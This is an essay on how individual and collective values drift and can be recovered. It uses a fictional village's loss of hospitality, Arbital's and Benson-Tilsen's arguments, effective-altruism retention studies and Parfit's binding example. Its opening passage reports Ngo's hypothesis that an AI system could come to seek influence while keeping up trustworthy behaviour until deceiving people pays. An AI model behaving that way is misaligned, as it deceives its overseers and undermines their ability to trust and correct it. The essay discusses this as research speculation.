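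Ngo regards the last two as helpful, so he doesn't think systematizing is bad in itself. The first is dangerous because it fits the old behaviour so well. A system that wants influence has good reason to comfort people, keep its promises and appear trustworthy, just as it did before. It now treats this behaviour as a means, but the behaviour may stay almost unchanged until the system could gain more influence by deceiving people. Ngo compares this to a politician who promises to govern well and thinks seriously about what he wants to do with power only after he has won the election.

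These are possibilities that Ngo sketches, not observations of actual systems. He also gives a reason for doubting the most extreme versions, in which an AI ends up with an absurdly simple goal, such as a particular arrangement of molecules. If a system is at least as attached to its existing values as people are to theirs, it will hesitate to adopt a goal that looks alien to it. But this is only partly reassuring because, as in the village example, a system might refuse one large change and still accept twenty small ones that add up to it.

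Values can also drift by becoming narrower, which Ngo calls value concretization. A system that wants resources in general may end up wanting only money if it trains only in settings where money is the one resource available. People who care about friendship may come to care only about their own few friends. In the village, people who had taken in refugees for years might grow fond of those families and feel nothing for new arrivals. They would still house their current guests and make the same judgments about them, so nobody would notice that the value had narrowed until someone new asked for shelter.

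## If values have drifted, how can they be recovered?

Sixty years after the contract village gave up hospitality, a woman with no money and no guarantor freezes to death outside the inn. A few villagers conclude that their values have drifted, and they want hospitality back. They could restore the custom as it was, go back to the point where the village went wrong and develop the value again from there, or rebuild something like hospitality from the values they hold now.

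### Three ways back

To restore hospitality, the villagers need records of what the founders did and why. They also have to care about guests as the founders did, and records alone can't make them care. Restoring the old custom would also bring back the founders' mistakes. Under that custom, the rich merchant got a bed but refugees did not, so the woman outside the inn would have been saved only if she was passing through.

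To rewind, the villagers have to find a particular error. Perhaps the council's minutes show that the village adopted contracts after a winter of thefts, and that the headman blamed lodgers when the thief was his nephew. The villagers can then ask how hospitality would have developed if nobody had believed the headman. The answer may differ from the old custom, since refugees were already arriving and the village would have had to decide what to do about them. Arbital recommends rewinding for people who had valued caloric. But if the villagers changed because they had grown richer and liked their privacy, they won't find a mistake in the minutes to go back to.

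The villagers start rebuilding hospitality from their belief in fair dealing. They already think that a contract signed at knifepoint doesn't bind anyone, because a bargain is fair only if both sides could have walked away. A woman in a snowstorm can't walk away from the only inn. Someone who accepts this has begun to care about how much people depend on others, as the village once did through hospitality. Douglass similarly used the Constitution, which slaveholders also accepted, to argue for freedom. The rebuilt value may still be incomplete, because villagers who shelter a guest out of fairness give her a bed but may not make her feel welcome.

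| Way back | What people need | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring | Records of the old verdicts and reasons, and people who can still feel their force | Old errors return as well |
| Rewinding | A record of the order of changes, a mistake they can identify, and feelings older than the mistake | People pick the starting point that suits them |
| Rebuilding | A dimension that the old and present values share | The old verdicts return for different reasons |

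### Who would want the old value back?

People who have lost a value completely have no reason of their own to want it back. Arbital's eraser, for example, doesn't value warmth and doesn't wish to. A convinced supporter of contracts would see a return to hospitality as drift. Of the three ways to recover a value, only rebuilding offers him a reason he already accepts.

Others have lost a value only in part. In the discussion of *Against value drift*, a post on a forum about doing good effectively, a San Francisco Bay Area resident described seeing extreme differences in wealth so often that they no longer caused the same flare of frustration. This felt like getting used to something rather than a change of mind. Another reader replied that if the resident's values had really changed, they wouldn't be worried.

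The reply is partly right, because the worry shows that the person still wants to care about inequality and so has a reason to try to recover the feeling. But people can want to care about something and still care less than they did, as when they regret that a friendship has faded, so the worry doesn't show how much of the person's concern is left.

Societies also lose values unevenly. If a few families on the upper farms still take in strangers, they can show the rest of the village what hospitality is like, which the minutes cannot do. But this doesn't entitle them to use any method that works. Ammann's objection to the cult that made Elsa love jazz would also apply to a cult that made people love hospitality.

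### Does reinterpretation leave a better trail?

A value is arguably easier to recover if it was reinterpreted than if it was discarded. Villagers who wrote down that they had redefined hospitality as protection for people who depend on them can read the record, see which verdicts they gave up, and reverse the change. If they had instead stopped caring about guests, they would have no definition to trace back.

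The argument does not account for people merging several values into one. Suppose the founders valued hospitality and courage, and their grandchildren restated both as care. The founders would have given a deed 6 points if it sheltered someone and 4 if it took courage, and the grandchildren give 10 points for care.

| Deed | Sheltered someone? | Took courage? | Founders' points |
|---|---|---|---|
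| Lodging the pedlar on a quiet night | Yes | No | 6 |
| Hiding the wounded man from his pursuers | Yes | Yes | 10 |
| Climbing the north face alone | No | Yes | 4 |

A great-grandchild who knows only that care is worth 10 can't work out the earlier weights of hospitality and courage. They could have been 6 and 4, but also 9 and 1. A record that the wounded man's host earned 10 points doesn't help, and neither would a hundred records of people who hid fugitives, because those deeds involved both values. One record of the pedlar's quiet night is enough, because it involved only hospitality. It shows that hospitality was worth 6, which leaves 4 for courage.

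The great-grandchild therefore needs a record of cases in which someone showed one of the two values without the other. But people who merge values have little reason to preserve such cases. The lone climber helped nobody, so he has no place in a morality of care, and parents may stop telling his story. The villagers would then lose the evidence for courage without anyone deciding to drop it.

Discarding can leave a better record than this. If the council had voted to stop honouring courage and had recorded its reasons and the climber's 4 points in the minutes, later villagers would know exactly what they had lost. They could reverse the vote without changing hospitality. When people lose a value silently, as Nigel Pleasants lost the prejudices of his childhood, they leave no record to retrace, and they can redefine a value just as silently. Few societies document their redefinitions as thoroughly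 as the scholastics, who wrote down every new ground for charging interest.

Whether later generations can find out what their ancestors valued depends more on the record than on whether those ancestors reinterpreted the value or discarded it. But reinterpretation keeps some of the old concern in use. Villagers who still open the door to people with nowhere else to go only have to widen a concern they already feel, while the contract villagers have to acquire it.

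### Why one feeling is not enough

Acquiring a value may be much harder than reading a record of it. The AI researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argues in *Ah Motiva 2* (2025) that a human value consists of many things at once, including habits, memories, skills and ways of paying attention, so nobody could remove it or put it back as a single item.

His main example is friendship. We notice a friend on the street sooner than we notice an acquaintance. Some activities are better with the friend, so doing them makes us miss the friend's company. These patterns are part of the friendship, and they can also repair it. If two friends have drifted apart, one spotting the other across the road may be enough to start them talking again.

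Then he imagines someone who has lost everything they knew about the friend and kept only a feeling of warmth. It isn't clear what would trigger the warmth, since the person could no longer recognise the friend. Even if they felt it, it might soon fade, with nothing to draw the two back into their old ways of being together. Benson-Tilsen grants that a whole friendship could conceivably grow from one emotional moment, but he thinks that only happens when people fall in love.

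Hospitality is probably like friendship in this respect. In the founders' time, cooks made more soup than the family needed, children learnt to listen for a knock in the wind, and every house had a bench wide enough to sleep on. A household that had grown careless could recover quickly, because the next knock brought these habits back into use. The contract villagers may feel pity for the woman outside the inn. But they have no spare soup or bench, and no idea what to say to a stranger at midnight, so the pity may pass before anyone acts on it.

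So it matters how early people notice the drift. While most of the habits are intact, the value can largely recover on its own. Once the habits have gone, the villagers may have to start with the practices, building benches and taking turns to answer the door, and hope that concern for the guests follows. One participant in a discussion of drift among charity workers thought that what people do usually changes before what they value. If so, there is some hope that people can also regain a value by first changing what they do, though a village might end up like the one with the tax-funded hostel, where people kept the practice without the concern.

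Benson-Tilsen qualifies his own argument. He thinks a trusted written message that somebody is a good friend could be enough to fix the value, and more compactly than the usual scattered habits do. This is true if the reader already wants to honour old friendships. But a villager who finds a note saying that travellers matter can treat it as a historical relic without coming to care about travellers.

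Benson-Tilsen also thinks some values are less spread out. People who want a parliament to make their decisions value a procedure, which he compares to a table because it supports many things without being part of them. A procedure is easier to restore from writing. The village could revive a rule that the council must hear anyone the innkeeper turns away, and have it working within a week. The rule would put that person in front of people who might care about her, though it wouldn't make them care. Benson-Tilsen warns that a procedure lasts only if it can deal with what is new. For example, a parliament that can't understand a powerful technology will lose control to people who can.

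Benson-Tilsen writes in the essay that abstraction is a gain and not a loss, because Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism didn't wipe out the details of Faraday's experiments. This seems to count against the worry about merged values. Physicists still have to connect the equations to a particular coil and magnet to apply them, and people who have restated hospitality as care still have to recognise a particular cold stranger. But we can look up the details of Faraday's experiments because he kept careful notebooks. The comparison holds for the villagers who merged the values, because they remember the climber and the pedlar, but less well for their great-grandchildren, who never met either and inherited only the word "care".

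### How far back should people go?

Someone who rewinds their values must decide how much to undo. People build explicit moral theories, such as the belief that everyone has equal rights, on top of feelings such as pity and anger. Arbital raises this question in discussing how a very intelligent AI system should work out what a person would want if they knew all the facts. People trying to correct their own values face the same question.

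Arbital's example is Alice, who believes in private property. She thinks things may change hands only by consent, because people deserve the rewards of their effort. Her parents raised her to value liberty and told her, correctly, that East Germany did worse economically than West Germany. One day she realises that everything she owns is made of atoms, and that her body constantly exchanges oxygen and carbon dioxide with air that belongs to everyone. She begins to doubt that anyone can own atoms.

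Alice could give up on ownership altogether, keep her theory and say that people own whatever atoms their things contain, or go back to her feelings about owning and deserving and work out a new theory from them. Someone who believed in divine command theory and then lost their faith has good reason to start again, because the theory depended on a belief they now think is false. Alice's theory didn't depend on any mistake that she can see, so she can keep it as it is. According to Arbital, it isn't obvious that she should start again.

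It considers three policies: to keep explicit theories unless this takes an enormous stretch, to distrust those that people reached by fragile reasoning, or to keep only the feelings. It gives three arguments for keeping theories:

- **Normality.** After correcting a mistake, people should by default still see mostly the same things as right.
- **Help.** Alice wouldn't feel helped by an adviser who threw away a theory she cherished and could point to no factual error in it.
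- **Fragility.** Nobody is born believing that every thinking being has rights. People reached this belief partly through ideas that may be false, such as that God created all souls equal, and Christian theology seems to have contributed to the movement against slavery. If we threw out everything we had learnt in this way, we would have no reason to expect to learn it again.

On the other side, Arbital argues that people are very bad at turning their feelings into theories. It claims that most of today's explicit moral theories are incoherent, evil or both, and that people often adopt them because they make a favoured group look good. A procedure that tried to respect all of these theories might never reach a coherent result.

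The fragility argument is the strongest of these, but it applies only to theories that no longer depend on the mistake that produced them. Belief in equal rights is one such theory, since people who don't believe in God can defend it by pointing to what slavery does to the enslaved. The divine right of kings still depends on the mistake, because without God's appointment a king has no better claim to rule than anyone else. Checking for this dependence is close to the policy of distrusting fragile reasoning, but it involves looking at what supports a theory now and not only at how people came to hold it. Benson-Tilsen's argument is another reason not to keep only the feelings, since people may not be able to rebuild much from a feeling alone.

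Arbital suggests that the choice probably depends on results nobody can yet foresee. If we kept only the feelings, we might lose most of our altruism and end up selfish and rather angry. If we kept the theories, we might end up with a jumble of claims about who is going to Hell. One proposal is to let a single person look at a policy's outcome and report only whether it is horrifying.

Arbital itself gives a counterexample. The ancient Greeks might have been horrified by how little the future would think of a glorious death in battle, and so picked the option that we consider wrong. Their horror would have shown how far our values are from theirs but not which of us had made a mistake, and our own horror would be no better as evidence.

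A defender of the proposal could say that horror is a reliable guide when an outcome is bad enough. That may be true of a future full of torture, but not of cases like the Greeks', where a respected value has merely lost its importance. Letting the observer ask for reasons would help. The Greeks didn't all agree about glory. In the *Odyssey*, the dead Achilles says he would rather be a poor man's hired hand than king of all the dead, and a Greek who remembered that line might have considered our indifference to glory more fairly.

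### People who stopped giving

Vegetarians lapse, believers leave their churches and activists drop out of their movements. Some effective altruists, who try to use evidence and reason to do as much good as they can, have tried to count how many people this happens to in their own movement. Their counts are informal and mostly cover small groups. In *Empirical data on value drift*, Savoie (2018) reported on 38 people he had met in his first year in the movement. All had considered themselves effective altruists for at least six months and had acted on it, for example by pledging a share of their income. He sorted them by how central the movement was to their lives, using donations of 50% or 10% of income as a rough measure.

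After five years, 9 of the 16 people in the 50% group and 8 of the 22 in the 10% group were still about as committed as before. The other 21 had become less committed, although most of those he spoke to had once been very confident that they would stay altruistic. Nobody had moved up from the 10% group. Many had been through a change such as starting work, moving to another city, marrying or having children.

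These numbers are weak evidence. Savoie calls the group a convenience sample, and it includes only people he stayed in touch with. Even in a random sample, 7 losses out of 16 would fit a true rate anywhere from about a quarter to two thirds. He later said that about three quarters of those who left the 50% group had moved to the 10% group, so only about two of the 16 gave up altogether.

Todd (2020), in *More empirical data on value drift*, compared these figures with several others. He counted people as having dropped out if they had both left the community and stopped doing work it considers valuable.

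| Group | Size | Dropped out | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early team of the Centre for Effective Altruism | 17 | 3 | 9 years |
| Everyone at a weekend retreat in 2014 | 69 | About 10 | 6 years |
| Speakers at that retreat | 24 | 1 | 6 years |
| People who had made major career changes | About 27 | None | About 2 years |
| People who answered a survey in 2014 | About 1,500 | About 40% | 4 years |

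The survey figure is inferred from how many people in 2018 said they had joined by 2014, so it counts anyone who skipped the later survey as having left. Todd guessed that about 10% of the most involved members would reduce their involvement over five years, compared with 40% of people who had pledged to donate but had few other ties to the movement. He thought friends and colleagues in the movement made the biggest difference. But people who care more may also be more likely to make such friends, and his figures can't separate the two explanations.

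Jurczyk (2019) interviewed 18 members for *Value drift in the effective altruism movement*. Most reported no significant drift, and those who did often mentioned lost contact with the community, competing values or burnout. However, people still in a movement are a poor source on why others left it. People may also leave without their own values having drifted. According to *The EA movement's values are drifting. You're allowed to stay*, a couple of participants in an earlier research project said they might leave if the movement's values drifted.

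We can learn little about recovery from these figures. Todd says he has seen people who appeared to have dropped out get involved again. In the discussion of Savoie's figures, one reader listed an early volunteer's current involvement as unknown, and another later reported that the volunteer had returned to work for the organisation. Neither report shows whether these people had lost a value and regained it, or had kept it all along and been busy.

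### Did their values change, or their incentives?

In *Against value drift*, Toon Alfrink argued that most people who leave the movement are responding to new incentives. On this view, a student who gives up altruism after starting a job at a bank still has the same motives, such as a wish for status and approval, but now gets more approval for buying a flat than for donating. If so, there is no lost value to recover, and the movement should offer its members more praise.

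Incentives probably explain part of the pattern, since so many people changed when they moved or started work. They are much less convincing as a general explanation of altruism. One reader mentioned Irena Sendler, who smuggled Jewish children out of the Warsaw ghetto, and Sophie Scholl, whom the Nazis executed for distributing leaflets. Both acted against the strongest incentives in their society. Another reader suggested that even they may have hoped for recognition, or the approval of one or two people close to them. But anyone can invent a hidden reward to explain any act, and it is simpler to suppose that they cared about other people.

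Circumstances can also stop people from acting on values they still hold. One woman wrote that after she had a baby, other effective altruists kept assuming she no longer cared about doing good, though nobody asked the child's father whether he wanted to stay at home. She pointed out that opportunities in the movement often spread by word of mouth. If people stop telling new parents about them, those parents will contribute less, which will seem to confirm the assumption.

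The remedy depends on whether people's values have changed or something is keeping them from acting on those values. A parent who still cares needs childcare and an invitation, and an attempt to win her back might insult her. One way to find out is to remove the obstacle and see whether the old behaviour returns, as it did when the villagers started answering the door again after the warden's hut burnt down. If a parent still ignores every opportunity once her children are at school, her values have probably changed.

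### Binding one's later self

Savoie's main advice was to make drift harder to act on. People who intend to donate later can put the money in a donor-advised fund, which can give only to charities, so they can't spend it on a fancier wedding. They can have an employer deduct donations from their pay, or choose training that is less useful outside altruistic work, such as development economics instead of general economics. They can also do some good now instead of preparing for years. Others in the movement recommend staying close to people who share one's values.

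The fund and the deductions keep money going to the charity even if the donor has stopped caring about it. This helps the people the charity serves, but it doesn't help the donor recover the value. Friends and regular practice do more for that, if Benson-Tilsen is right that a value consists largely of habits that support each other.

Binding oneself also blocks improvements. Derek Parfit imagined a young nineteenth-century Russian socialist who will inherit large estates and intends to give them to the peasants. He fears his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks, and tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as no longer existing.

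Years later, her husband, now middle-aged, asks her to cancel the document. She can keep her promise, but she can't tell from the promise alone whether he has lost his ideals or learnt something. It would have helped if he had also left her a letter when he was young, describing the changes of mind he would accept, as some effective altruists advise people to do for their future selves. Following that letter, she might agree if he had discovered that moneylenders would take the land from the peasants within a year, but she would refuse if he had only grown fond of the house.
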